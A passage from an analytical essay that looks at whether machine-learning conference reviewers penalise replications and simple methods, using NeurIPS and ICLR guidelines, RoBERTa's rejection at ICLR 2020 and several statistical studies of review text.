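| ICML 2026 | Soundness, presentation, significance and originality 1–4; overall 1–6 | No explicit rule |
| AISTATS 2026 | Verbal grades for soundness, significance and novelty; overall 1–7 | Results like the baselines' can count as "not significant" |
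| ACL Rolling Review | Soundness, excitement and overall | No, unless the authors claim a record |

### The rules for negative results at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS (2026) kept the broad definition of originality for General papers and added new metrics and new problem framings as examples. Reviewers fill in the same form for all five contribution types but interpret the criteria differently for each. A theory paper, for example, needs no experiments. A use-inspired paper may apply existing methods in a new setting, but should analyse why its choices worked or failed.

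Negative results must meet a high bar for both significance and originality. The finding must be surprising, which NeurIPS explains as running counter to "a popularly held understanding". Its example of a paper that fails this test is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot separate groups whose boundary is curved. The proof could be rigorous, clear and important, but readers would expect the result. The paper must also support its finding with deeper analysis, not just report that an experiment turned out badly.

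The NeurIPS instructions don't require authors who find a problem to say how to fix it. Bowers's group could have cited this to an editor when its critical papers met the objection that they offered no solution.

When NeurIPS (2026) announced the contribution types, it gave two papers as examples of negative results. One proved that a risk score cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. The other showed that the usual explanations for why classical models work on new data could not explain why neural networks do. Neither paper is a replication, and a researcher with a careful but modest null result would probably not see much resemblance to their own work. NeurIPS gives authors the same warning about the high bar when they choose a type, so some may decide not to submit under the negative-results type.

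The high bar has a reasonable purpose, which is to prevent the flood of failed ideas that Boulesteix and Eugster worried about. But a failed replication differs from a failed idea because other people may already be relying on the original result.

### Three imagined papers

In the imaginary contest to name the animal in a photograph, a team has added a new layer to last year's network and set a record of 92%. Three other labs then write papers about it and submit them to NeurIPS 2026.

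The first lab writes its own code, takes new photographs and finds that the layer helps as much as the team reported. This isn't a negative result, so the lab chooses General. Reviewers must then decide whether a confirmation provides "novel insights" into an existing method. A sympathetic reviewer could say it does, because nobody knew whether the layer would help on other photographs, while another could say everybody already believed it would. The guidelines support either answer. The lab would be safer if it also worked out when the layer stops helping, but that would require more than replication.

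The second lab runs the same test and finds no gain. If it chooses Negative Results, its chances of acceptance depend heavily on how popular the layer is. The failure is surprising and significant if hundreds of labs use the layer, but not if the layer is one of many that set small records and nobody has strong views about it. The lab also has to analyse what went wrong, perhaps by showing that the network had learned to recognize backgrounds in the original photographs.

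Under General, the same paper would only need to provide an insight or highlight an important property of an existing method, and a finding that a layer doesn't help seems to qualify. So a lab with a negative result may do better to submit under General than under Negative Results. It has to choose before submitting, because nobody can change the type afterward.

The third lab retunes last year's network and reaches 92% without the layer. Under the written guidelines, this is the easiest of the three to defend as a General submission. The lab evaluates an existing method, learns that the layer is unnecessary and, if the old network runs faster, also shows a gain in efficiency. The General guidelines don't require it to beat 92%. At AISTATS, a reviewer could call a result that only matches 92% "not significant".

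All three labs could also consider a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS (2026) lists replication studies among the contributions it accepts.

The demand for surprise makes some sense, because surprising results change people's minds more. Suppose researchers believe in 1,000 published gains, 900 of them are real, and a re-test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Re-tests would confirm 820 gains, of which 810 are real, and fail to confirm 180, of which 90 are real. A confirmation would therefore raise the chance that a gain is real from 90% to about 99%, while a failure would lower it to 50%.

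But 90 of the 180 failed re-tests would be of real gains. If a conference published only the surprising re-tests, half of its refutations would be wrong, and readers would see none of the 820 confirmations. The requirement for deeper analysis should catch many of these mistakes, since it is hard to find a convincing explanation for a failure that happened by chance.

The demand makes less sense when opinion is divided. If a gain has an even chance of being real, the same re-test raises that chance to 90% or lowers it to 10%, so readers learn a lot either way, even though neither result contradicts a popular belief. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) avoids this problem by judging whether a paper's claims are well supported and would interest some readers.

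### Why organizers write rules against a habit

An ICLR 2026 reviewer who rejected a paper only because it did not achieve state-of-the-art results was going against the conference's guidance, and the authors could say so in their response. But the rule doesn't show how many reviewers did this, and instructions can have little effect. Rogers and Augenstein give the example of AAAI 2013, a large artificial-intelligence conference. Its organizers wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers and told reviewers how to calculate an overall mark from the individual ones, but reviewers often ignored these instructions.

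The warnings are some evidence that reviewers do demand record scores, because organizers have little reason to warn against a mistake that nobody makes. *Reviewing Advice* (2021), from the organizers of the language-processing conference ACL-IJCNLP, says that some reviewers at earlier conferences gave low scores to any system that didn't reach the state of the art. It tells area chairs to check for this and other poor reasons for low scores. *Reviewing in NLP*, a tutorial for new reviewers by Cohen, Fort and colleagues, quotes a real or slightly reworded review that named the failure to beat the state of the art as a paper's main weakness.

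None of this shows how common the problem is. "Some reviewers" could mean one in fifty or one in three, and organizers probably hear more from authors with a grievance than from those who got a fair review. The ACL-IJCNLP organizers mention that people increasingly share bad reviews on social media, which would make the problem more visible even if it were no more common.

The warnings are also not all separate observations. The ACL-IJCNLP organizers adapted their advice from two earlier conferences. ACL Rolling Review calls record results "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a contribution, a phrase that also appears in The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*. The most direct admissions come from language processing, so they are weaker evidence about NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

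The ACL Rolling Review list also includes opposite mistakes. It warns reviewers against rejecting a paper because its results are unsurprising or because they contradict what the reviewers expected, and against complaining that a paper isn't novel or that it has no precedent. Reviewers may well make all of these mistakes, but the list can't show which are most common.

Comparing reviews from before and after a change in the instructions could show whether the wording matters. Rogers and Augenstein complain that organizers change many things at once and never check the results. Between 2022 and 2025, NeurIPS changed its definition of originality, the individual marks and the overall scale, so comparing reviews from those two years would not show which change caused a difference.

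## Individual papers: what their reviewers wrote

RoBERTa, a language model paper since cited more than 20,000 times, is the best-known example behind the complaint. All three of its reviewers at ICLR 2020 recommended accepting it, though only weakly, and the conference still rejected it. RoBERTa improved an existing model by training it better. The marks and decisions for other papers that year only partly support the explanation that ICLR rejected it for lacking a new method.

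### What RoBERTa changed

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by guessing hidden words in a text. By the summer of 2019 newer models had overtaken it, most recently XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a text in a shuffled order. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *RoBERTa* that it was hard to tell why the newer models did better, because training was too expensive for researchers to do much tuning and teams used different amounts of text, some of it private.

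The team, from Facebook and the University of Washington, therefore kept BERT's basic design and varied how they trained it. In the version they sent to ICLR, *RoBERTa*, they called this "a replication study". The teachers of Stanford CS224u, a course on language understanding, set the two recipes side by side. The main differences are these:

- **Hidden words.** BERT's developers chose which words to hide before training began. RoBERTa's developers made a new choice each time the model saw a passage.
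- **The second task.** BERT also had to guess whether one passage followed another in the original document. RoBERTa did without this task.
- **Batch size.** BERT adjusted its settings after every 256 examples, and RoBERTa after every few thousand.
- **Text.** BERT learned from books and English Wikipedia. RoBERTa's developers added news, web pages and stories, which gave it about ten times as much text.

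Choosing new words to hide and dropping the second task helped only slightly, if at all. To find out what did matter, the team added text and training time in stages. The table gives their results on two benchmarks. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD 2.0, it answers questions about a passage and has to notice when the passage contains no answer.

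| Model (large version) | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| XLNet, books and Wikipedia only | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| XLNet, more text | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia only | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text, three times as many training steps | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text, five times as many training steps | 90.2 | 89.4 |

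RoBERTa scored 3.6 points higher than BERT on MNLI, and 2.4 of those points came before the team added any training text. On SQuAD 2.0, it scored 7.6 points higher, with 5.5 of those points coming before the added text. Liu and colleagues concluded that Google had badly undertrained BERT. XLNet's developers had therefore compared their model with a weak baseline, so its lead over BERT was poor evidence that shuffling the order of words helps.

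When both models learned only from books and Wikipedia, RoBERTa was ahead on one benchmark and XLNet on the other, so the study did not show that BERT's way of learning was better than XLNet's. According to Facebook AI's *RoBERTa* announcement, the model scored 88.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, which tied it with XLNet for the top score. *BERT Is Back*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the reasonable objection that the comparison would be fairer if somebody tuned the rival models just as rigorously. It also noted that XLNet had held the lead for less than a month.

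The submission did most of what Lipton and Steinhardt ask for. It changed a few things at a time and reported which of them mattered. Reviewers had much more reason to criticize its novelty than its results, because it claimed state-of-the-art performance but its main lesson was to train an old model for longer on more text.

### Three weak accepts and a rejection

Reviewers at ICLR 2020 could give a paper 1 (reject), 3 (weak reject), 6 (weak accept) or 8 (accept). *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data* (shaohua0116, 2019) contains the scores and decisions for all 2,594 submissions, saved in December 2019. RoBERTa's three reviewers each gave it a 6.

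RoBERTa was one of 199 papers, ranked 360 to 558 in the list, whose marks averaged exactly 6. ICLR accepted 156 of them (78%) and rejected 43, including RoBERTa. It also accepted at least 64 papers with lower averages. The area chair could therefore have accepted RoBERTa without overruling anyone.

But 42 other papers in that block were also rejected, so it would be odd to look for an explanation specific to RoBERTa. Several of the others proposed plainly new methods. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* introduced a network made of modules that work mostly independently, and *Test-Time Training* let a model keep learning from the examples it was being tested on. UNITER was a new model for handling images and text together. All three received straight 6s, were rejected, and later appeared at major conferences. The highest-ranked rejection in the list, a summarization model called TED, had scores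 of 6, 8 and 8. Area chairs were evidently willing to reject new methods that reviewers liked.

Other papers about BERT give better support to the usual story that reviewers reward novelty. ALBERT and ELECTRA went to the same conference as RoBERTa, and each got scores of 8, 8 and 6. ALBERT made BERT much smaller by having its layers share the same settings. ELECTRA replaced BERT's guessing task with one in which the model has to spot which words in a text another network has swapped. Unlike RoBERTa, both papers had an idea that a reviewer could describe in a sentence and call new.

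ALBERT and ELECTRA also had advantages over RoBERTa besides novelty. ALBERT reported higher scores on the same benchmarks, and ELECTRA roughly matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computing power. A reviewer who didn't care about novelty could therefore have preferred either paper. TinyBERT did have a new idea, a procedure for training a small model to imitate BERT, but it received scores of 6, 8 and 3 and was also rejected.

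The marks may therefore reflect a penalty for lack of novelty, but three reviewers could also all write "weak accept" for a paper they find original if they doubt its experiments.

### PPO and the paper that took it apart

One of the best-received papers at ICLR 2020 was a critical study of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. Its reception suggests that reviewers sometimes valued work without a new method.

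In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and those that lead to more reward become more likely. If a single update changes the program's behavior too much, the program can get worse and then have only bad experience to learn from. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), prevents this by constraining each update, but the constraint is complicated to compute. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler way to get some of the same benefit.

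PPO compares the probability of an action under the new behavior with its probability under the old. Call the ratio of the two *r*, and let *A* be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO then maximizes the average of

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* )

where "clip" means that any ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 counts as 1.2. (The width of the range is adjustable.) Suppose the program chose a good action 10% of the time. Raising that to 12% improves the total, but raising it further adds nothing, so the update has no reason to go beyond 12%.

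Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO was much simpler to implement than TRPO and did better than other methods of its type on simulated robots and Atari games. Black thinks reviewers underrate contributions like this, which replace a complex algorithm with a simple one.

*Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, submitted to ICLR 2020, examined why PPO outperformed TRPO. The researchers studied code details that papers mention briefly or not at all, such as how a program rescales its rewards. They found that most of PPO's advantage came from these details rather than from its clipping. The paper proposed no new algorithm and reported no state-of-the-art result. All three reviewers gave it 8, the highest score available, and ICLR selected it for one of 48 talks.

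The paper may have done better than RoBERTa because its finding was more surprising. Many researchers believed that clipping made PPO work, and the paper gave them a reason to change their minds. Fewer would have been surprised that a language model improves with more training. If surprise was the reason, reviewers were already applying something like the test that NeurIPS set for negative results in 2026. They may also simply have found the paper's experiments more thorough.

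### Other re-examinations from the same year

Like *Implementation Matters*, two papers that tested neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network, were exceptions. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* found that leading search programs did about as well, on average, as choosing designs at random. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* compared eight search methods on five datasets and found that many barely beat an average design. ICLR accepted both, although one reviewer gave the second paper a 1, the lowest possible mark, while the other two gave it an 8.

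Three more accepted papers had straight 6s like RoBERTa's:

- *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* tested methods that pay a program extra reward for exploring. They helped on one famously hard Atari game, but across other games they did no better than taking a random action now and then.
- *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* showed that a standard network with ordinary fine-tuning could beat elaborate methods for learning from a handful of pictures.
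- *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* is probably the closest to RoBERTa. It rechecked the settings that researchers habitually use when they adapt a trained network to a new task.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared recent methods for learning from recorded data with simple alternatives, and found that many of the recent complications were unnecessary. It too received a 6 from every reviewer, but ICLR rejected it.

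| Paper at ICLR 2020 | Main contribution | Marks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* | Explains an earlier gain | 8, 8, 8 | Talk |
| ALBERT | New method | 8, 8, 6 | Spotlight |
| ELECTRA | New method | 8, 8, 6 | Poster |
| *Evaluating the Search Phase* | Re-test | 6, 6, 6 | Poster |
| *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* | Simple method does as well or better | 6, 6, 6 | Poster |
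| *Rethinking the Hyperparameters* | Retuning | 6, 6, 6 | Poster |
| *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods* | Re-test | 6, 6 | Poster |
| RoBERTa | Retuning | 6, 6, 6 | Rejected |
| *Behavior Regularized Offline RL* | Simple method does as well or better | 6, 6, 6 | Rejected |
| *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* | New method | 6, 6, 6 | Rejected |
| *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* | Re-test | 8, 8, 1 | Poster |
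| TinyBERT | New method | 6, 8, 3 | Rejected |

Six of the papers in the table that averaged exactly 6 re-examine existing methods or defend simple ones. ICLR accepted four of the six (67%), compared with 78% of all the papers in the table with that average. The difference means very little, because if each of the six had a 78% chance of acceptance, there would still be a 39% chance of two or more rejections. Someone else might also classify the papers differently, since many both criticize old methods and propose a new one.

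A more serious weakness of comparing papers with equal marks is that it can show only whether area chairs treated re-examinations more harshly than the reviewers did, not whether the reviewers themselves were harsh. A replication that bored the reviewers would have got 3s and been left out of the comparison. Finding out whether reviewers were harsh requires looking at replications with every kind of mark, including little-known ones.

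### ConvMixer

ConvMixer concerns simplicity, and its history is harder to interpret. Vision transformers, which adapt a design from language models, had begun to beat the older convolutional networks at recognizing pictures. Their first step was to cut each picture into small square patches. In *Patches Are All You Need?*, submitted to ICLR 2022, Trockman and Kolter asked whether the better results came from the transformer design or from the patches.

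To find out, they built a very plain network that uses patches but no transformer. It cuts up the picture, then repeats two steps. The first combines information from neighboring patches, separately for each kind of feature the network has learned to detect. The second combines the features within each patch. He (2021) reported for the technology outlet Synced that the network's accuracy on ImageNet was 81.4% with 52 million adjustable settings and 80.2% with 21 million.

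The best networks of 2021 scored higher, at about 90%, but they were far larger and had been trained on far more images. ConvMixer did better than standard networks and vision transformers of similar size trained on similar data, which is the relevant comparison for Trockman and Kolter's question.

There were also fair grounds for doubt. A good score from a network with patches doesn't prove that the patches are responsible. A better test would compare the same network with and without them, or with patches of different sizes. A network with few settings also isn't necessarily fast, because it may use each setting many times on every picture. In the abstract of the published version of *Patches Are All You Need?*, Trockman and Kolter claimed only "some evidence" for their answer.

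The paper did not appear at ICLR in 2022. The journal TMLR published it in 2023 with a Featured Certification, which the journal gives to its best papers. The paper then appeared as a poster at ICLR in May 2024, more than two years after it was first submitted.

The two-year delay alone can't show that ICLR's reviewers disliked the paper's simplicity. A paper can take that long because it needs more experiments, and the version that TMLR praised may have been better than the one ICLR saw.

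### Does later success prove the reviewers wrong?

People usually treat RoBERTa's citations as the decisive part of its story. The citations do show that the paper was useful to many people. But Facebook also released the trained model and its code for free, and a researcher who downloads the model has to cite the paper. Many of the citations therefore come from researchers who needed a good language model, and have little to do with what the paper found about BERT. Reviewers asked to judge a contribution to knowledge might reasonably have given the free model little weight, though they might have been wrong to do so if the purpose of a conference is to help other researchers.

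PPO shows how far an algorithm's popularity can differ from its merit. It helped popularize training language models on human feedback, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers still use variants of it. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that this is because the field has no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking of algorithms, not because nobody has invented anything better.

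Vinitsky argues that people care about an algorithm's Atari results only as a sign of how well it will do on some other problem, which the paper usually doesn't name. Researchers don't know how to predict one from the other, so an algorithm better than PPO could win on several benchmarks and still not replace it. Vinitsky adds that the field lacks consistent statistical procedures, a point others had already made.

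If Vinitsky is right, PPO's ten years of use are weak evidence that it was the best choice, or that anyone who doubted it in 2017 was wrong. The same argument weakens the case for reviewers demanding state-of-the-art results, because it implies that such results in reinforcement learning are little help in choosing an algorithm.

### Why famous rejections mislead

People compile lists of rejected papers that later succeeded, but not of dull replications that were rejected and forgotten, or of accepted papers that nobody read. A list of famous rejections is bound to make reviewers look foolish, because it includes only papers whose reviewers turned out to be wrong in some sense.

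Such a list is also likely to contain too many simple methods, even if reviewers have nothing against simplicity, because a simple method is easier to use and so probably has a better chance of catching on. Suppose a conference receives 400 papers with simple methods and 1,600 with complicated ones, and accepts a quarter of each. Suppose also that 4% of the simple methods and 1% of the complicated ones eventually become famous, whether or not the conference accepts them.

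| | Simple methods | Complicated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 400 | 1,600 |
| Rejected | 300 | 1,200 |
| Rejected and later famous | 12 | 12 |
| Accepted | 100 | 400 |
| Accepted and later famous | 4 | 4 |

In this example, reviewers treated simple methods and other methods exactly alike. But simple methods make up half of the 24 famous rejections and only a fifth of the submissions, so someone who read only the rejection stories would naturally conclude that reviewers are prejudiced against simple work. To see the mistake, one has to look at the famous papers that the conference accepted, half of which are also simple.

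To avoid this problem, researchers have to start from all submissions, not just the successful ones, as Feng, Slud and colleagues (2020) did when they compared ICLR review scores with the papers' later impact.

A single review can prove that a reviewer gave a particular reason. For example, the NeurIPS reviewer of the protein-docking paper objected that it applied an existing technique in a new domain, which shows that reviewers sometimes do this. One review isn't enough to tell how many others do, or whether this reviewer would have accepted the paper if the technique had been new. Reviewers can easily write "limited novelty" about a paper they found boring or didn't quite believe, and another set of reviewers might not have written it at all.

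## Statistical studies of public reviews

At ICLR, reviewers who criticize a paper's novelty tend to give it a low rating, and the link is stronger than for criticism of experiments, methods or writing. Complaints that a paper lacks state-of-the-art results seem to matter less, though researchers have measured them less well. The studies that count criticisms across thousands of reviews don't separate replication and simplification papers from the rest, so they are much better for testing whether reviewers reward novelty than whether they reject replications for lacking it.

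### Three complaints that counts can mix up

Suppose the lab that reached 92% by retuning last year's animal-naming network, without the new layer, gets three negative reviews. The first reviewer objects that the network is a year old, the second that 92% only equals the record, and the third that the lab spent weeks tuning the old network but never retuned the new one.

Of the three reviewers' complaints, the one about the network's age concerns novelty, the one about the record concerns high scores, and the one about tuning concerns rigor. A careless count would record all three as demands for something newer and better.

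Researchers who count criticisms in reviews have to choose a category for remarks like these. Kargaran and colleagues categorized the criticisms in ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. In *LAZYREVIEW: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for poor objections in reviews of language-processing papers. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) extracted criticisms from almost 300,000 ICLR reviews and from reviews at other conferences and journals. The table lists the closest category in each study.

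| Complaint | Kargaran and colleagues | Purkayastha and colleagues | Gusev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | Novelty and contribution | "Not novel" or "too simple" | Novelty |
| No best score | Results, under "marginal gains" | "Not SOTA" | Weak results |
| Weak baselines | Experiments and evaluation, along with small datasets and missing ablations | No category of its own; some cases fall under "extra experiment" | Baselines and comparisons |

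The categories overlap in practice. "Incremental" can mean a small change to a method or a small rise in a score, and Kargaran and colleagues count "incremental improvement" as novelty in both cases.

### What goes with a low rating

The archive that Kargaran and colleagues collected has 19,077 papers and 74,776 reviews. They chose 4,000 of the papers and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label each strength and weakness that the reviewers mentioned. Then they tested how well the labels predicted each reviewer's rating from before the authors replied. These were the strongest predictors:

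| What the reviewer wrote | Average size of coefficient |
|---|---|
| Criticism of novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Criticism of experiments | 0.32 |
| Length of the weaknesses section | 0.25 |
| Criticism of methods | 0.23 |
| Praise for the writing | 0.23 |
| Criticism of motivation | 0.20 |
| Praise for methods | 0.20 |
| Length of the strengths section | 0.19 |
| Praise for results | 0.19 |
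| Praise for experiments | 0.18 |
| Praise for novelty and contribution | 0.18 |

Criticism of results, which includes complaints about marginal gains, is not in the list. This is some evidence that ICLR reviewers care more about novelty than about state-of-the-art results, though counting "incremental" as a criticism of novelty weakens that evidence.

Reviewers who criticized novelty most often said that a paper overlapped with earlier work, lacked originality or made no clear contribution. The most common complaints about experiments were weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and results that would be hard to reproduce. Much of the criticism of experiments is therefore the kind that Lipton and Steinhardt want more of.

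#### What the number 0.47 means

The coefficient comes from a multinomial logistic regression, a standard way to predict which of several groups something belongs to. It works like this:

1. Kargaran and colleagues put the ratings into four groups: 1 or 3, 5, 6, and 8 or 10. (ICLR had no other ratings in those years.)
2. For each review, they recorded which kinds of criticism and praise appeared and how many words the reviewer wrote. They put these features on a common scale, so that a word count in the hundreds would not swamp everything else.
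3. For each group, the model multiplies every feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. It then converts the four totals into four probabilities. A positive coefficient makes a group more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.
4. Criticism of novelty therefore has four coefficients, one for each group. Kargaran and colleagues dropped the minus signs and took the average, which was 0.47.

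The published results give only the average size of the four coefficients, but invented values can illustrate its effect. Coefficients of 0.70 for the lowest ratings (1 or 3), 0.24 for a 5, −0.34 for a 6 and −0.60 for the highest ratings (8 or 10) have an average size of 0.47, ignoring sign. If a review would otherwise have a 25% chance of falling in each group, adding one unit of novelty criticism on the common scale raises the chance of a 1 or 3 to 44% and lowers the chance of an 8 or 10 to 12%. If the coefficients shrank in proportion until they averaged 0.32, as for criticism of experiments, the same increase would give 38% and 16%.

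The 0.47 is reported without a sign, so the direction of the effect is clear only from Kargaran and colleagues' other finding that reviewers mention fewer weaknesses as their ratings rise. The figure also doesn't mean that novelty determines 47% of the rating, or that a complaint about novelty lowers the rating by 0.47 points.

The full model predicts ratings only moderately well, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A model that used only how many words reviewers wrote scored 0.43, so adding what they criticized and praised improved the predictions fairly little.

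#### Why it is not a causal effect

Kargaran and colleagues call their results correlational. To conclude that a lack of novelty lowers ratings, one would have to rule out several other explanations.

A reviewer may decide on the rating first and look for reasons afterward, in which case forbidding the phrase "limited novelty" would change the wording of the review without changing the rating.

Papers without new ideas may be worse in other ways. The model adjusts for weak experiments only when the reviewer mentioned them, and a reviewer who stops reading closely after recognizing an old method may not notice weak baselines.

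The size of a coefficient also depends on how common a remark is. If reviewers ask for more experiments in good and bad papers alike, the request doesn't help distinguish them, even if reviewers care a lot about experiments. This may also explain why praise for novelty comes last in the table. If reviewers call most papers novel in the strengths section, as a courtesy or because the authors said so, the praise doesn't help the model distinguish good papers from bad ones.

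Some of the labels are probably wrong. Two of the researchers developed the categories from reviews of 30 papers, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 84% of the time on the ten papers they used as a check. But the instructions required GPT-4o to pick an existing category even for a connection as weak as 1%, so some vague remarks may have ended up under novelty. The 4,000 papers also weren't a random sample, because Kargaran and colleagues balanced them by what happened to their scores after the authors replied.

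ICLR reviewers also mark each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution out of 4, which avoids the labeling problem. The overall rating follows the contribution mark most closely, then soundness. On average, papers accepted as posters got 2.67 for contribution and rejected papers got 2.27, a gap of 0.40. The gap was 0.36 for soundness and 0.32 for presentation. Because the three gaps are similar, these marks don't show that novelty in particular was the reason for acceptance.

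### What reviewers mean by "not novel"

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, read what ICLR 2025 reviewers wrote about the novelty of 182 papers. They chose papers whose reviews used words such as "original", "incremental" and "prior work" unusually often, so the reviews probably discuss novelty more thoroughly than most. Their main aim was to build a program that assesses novelty the way human reviewers do.

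They describe four habits:

- Reviewers check the authors' account of earlier work instead of taking it on trust.
- Some judge the paper's novelty as a whole, and others take each claimed contribution in turn.
- Some look for a new method, and others judge the complete system. They also expect different things from a young field and a mature one.
- They look for earlier work that the authors left out, and they separate improvements in implementation from new concepts.

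These are mostly good habits, and a reviewer who has them would satisfy ACL Rolling Review's demand for references. Distinguishing implementation from concepts is the habit most likely to hurt simplification work, because a reviewer could easily dismiss gains like RoBERTa's as implementation. But *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* is about such details, and its reviewers gave it top marks.

Reviewers often disagree about whether the same paper is novel. When Afzal and colleagues compared human assessments of the same papers' novelty, the conclusions matched in 63% of cases and the reasoning in 65%. A language model wrote up the reviewers' scattered remarks as short assessments and then judged whether they matched, so the figures depend on that model. If they are roughly right, the outcome for a paper with no new method depends heavily on which reviewers it gets.

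ICLR accepted 50 of the 182 papers with long discussions of novelty, or 27%, compared with about 32% of all submissions that year. Many of these discussions were presumably favorable.

In *PRISM*, Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) tried to check whether reviewers were right when they said that somebody had done the work before, which counts of complaints and measures of agreement cannot show. They took 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, extracted each claim about novelty from the human reviews and from reviews by five AI systems, and searched for earlier publications that supported or contradicted it. One of the AI systems did at least as well as the human reviewers at making claims that the literature supported. However, the check used only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers, so a reviewer who knew of a method described only in an appendix would get no credit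 for pointing it out.

### How common the poor objections are

Purkayastha and colleagues used ACL Rolling Review's list of objections to reconsider as their set of categories. They started with 684 reviews of 476 papers, which the system had collected in 2022. They used GPT-4 to pick out 1,776 passages from the weaknesses sections that might match an objection on the list. Experts labeled 500 of these passages, and a smaller language model trained on those labels classified the other 1,276.

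Among the passages that experts labeled, the most common poor objection was an unjustified request for extra experiments, followed by complaints about a lack of novelty and about language errors. Objections that a paper did not beat the state of the art or that its method was too simple were less common.

One of the "too simple" passages is close to what Black describes. The reviewer wrote that the method amounted to "playing with the temperature settings" of an existing model, and doubted that this was enough for a full paper. The reviewer had no complaint about what was already in the paper. In another passage, the reviewer regrets a lack of technical novelty and adds that the method improved only slightly on choosing data at random. Purkayastha and colleagues use this passage as an example of a different complaint, that the results are not surprising, so counting only the labels would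 miss both the demand for novelty and the doubt about the gain.

The experts found these decisions hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.52 once they had clearer definitions and examples. New annotators using the same material reached 0.48.

Complaints about novelty and about missing state-of-the-art results made up a larger share of the part that the language model labeled than of the part that experts labeled. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that this reflects how quickly the state of the art advances in machine learning. But both parts come from the same set of reviews, so the speed of the field can't explain the difference. The model's mistakes could, since it chose the experts' exact label only 59% of the time in its best test.

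These figures also don't measure the share of all reviews that contain a poor objection about novelty. GPT-4 searched only for suspicious passages, and experts who checked 100 of the passages it chose found about a quarter of them acceptable. Purkayastha and colleagues also cite the organizers of ACL 2023, who found that objections of this kind made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all reviews either.

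Pointing out poor objections to reviewers seems to help them write better reviews. Purkayastha and colleagues asked two pairs of doctoral students to rewrite 50 reviews. Both pairs had the official guidelines, and one pair also had labels that marked the poor objections. Judges preferred the reviews written with labels in 70% of comparisons, both for being constructive and for justifying their points. Only four people did the rewriting, so individual skill may account for some of the difference.

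### From ratings to acceptance

In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied decisions on 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. They found that disagreement among reviewers usually, but not always, lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.

Among papers with an average score above 6, the rejected ones had more widely spread scores than the accepted ones. Jung and colleagues infer that one very negative review can outweigh several good ones. If so, a replication that impressed three reviewers could still be rejected because a fourth insisted on a new method. But ICLR accepted *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* with scores of 8, 8 and 1, so a very negative review doesn't always lead to rejection. Among papers with an average below 5, the accepted ones had more widely spread scores, presumably because one enthusiastic reviewer had persuaded the area chair.

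Papers with average scores between 5 and 6 had a 32.7% chance of acceptance. When a program was used to classify the tone of comments, the chance was 35.4% for papers with mostly positive comments and 18.8% for those with mostly negative ones. Papers with similar scores can therefore have quite different prospects depending on the tone of their reviews, although the negatively reviewed papers may also have had slightly lower scores within that range. The reviewers' confidence made almost no difference, averaging 3.58 out of 5 for accepted borderline papers and 3.61 for rejected ones.

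Jung and colleagues emphasize that acceptance depends on more than novelty. Weak and borderline papers did better when their authors replied quickly and at length. Papers submitted at least a week before the deadline had a 44.0% acceptance rate, compared with 38.9% overall.

Submitting earlier may not in itself improve a paper's chances. A well-organized team is likely to finish early, answer reviewers promptly and run careful experiments, and the careful experiments might account for its success. Last-minute submissions also did better than average, at about 43%, which is hard to reconcile with a simple benefit from being early. None of these figures compares the effect of a quick reply with that of a new method.

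### Scores and later influence

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) examined 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found almost no relationship between reviewers' assessments and whether a paper changed the direction of research. Any preference reviewers have for novelty therefore doesn't seem to help them spot such papers.

Huang used citation patterns to measure how disruptive each paper was. The method follows chains of citations backward and forward to produce two vectors, one representing the work a paper drew on and the other the work that came after it. A paper scores 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, meaning research carried on as before, and 1 if they are unrelated.

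The correlation between reviewers' average score and a paper's measured disruptiveness was −0.003, on a scale from −1 to 1. Accepted papers averaged 0.760 for disruptiveness and rejected papers 0.762. Of the rejected papers, 10.3% were among the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones.

The measure has problems that could produce this result even if reviewers were good judges, so the result may be a less serious criticism of reviewers who say they are looking for new ideas than it appears.

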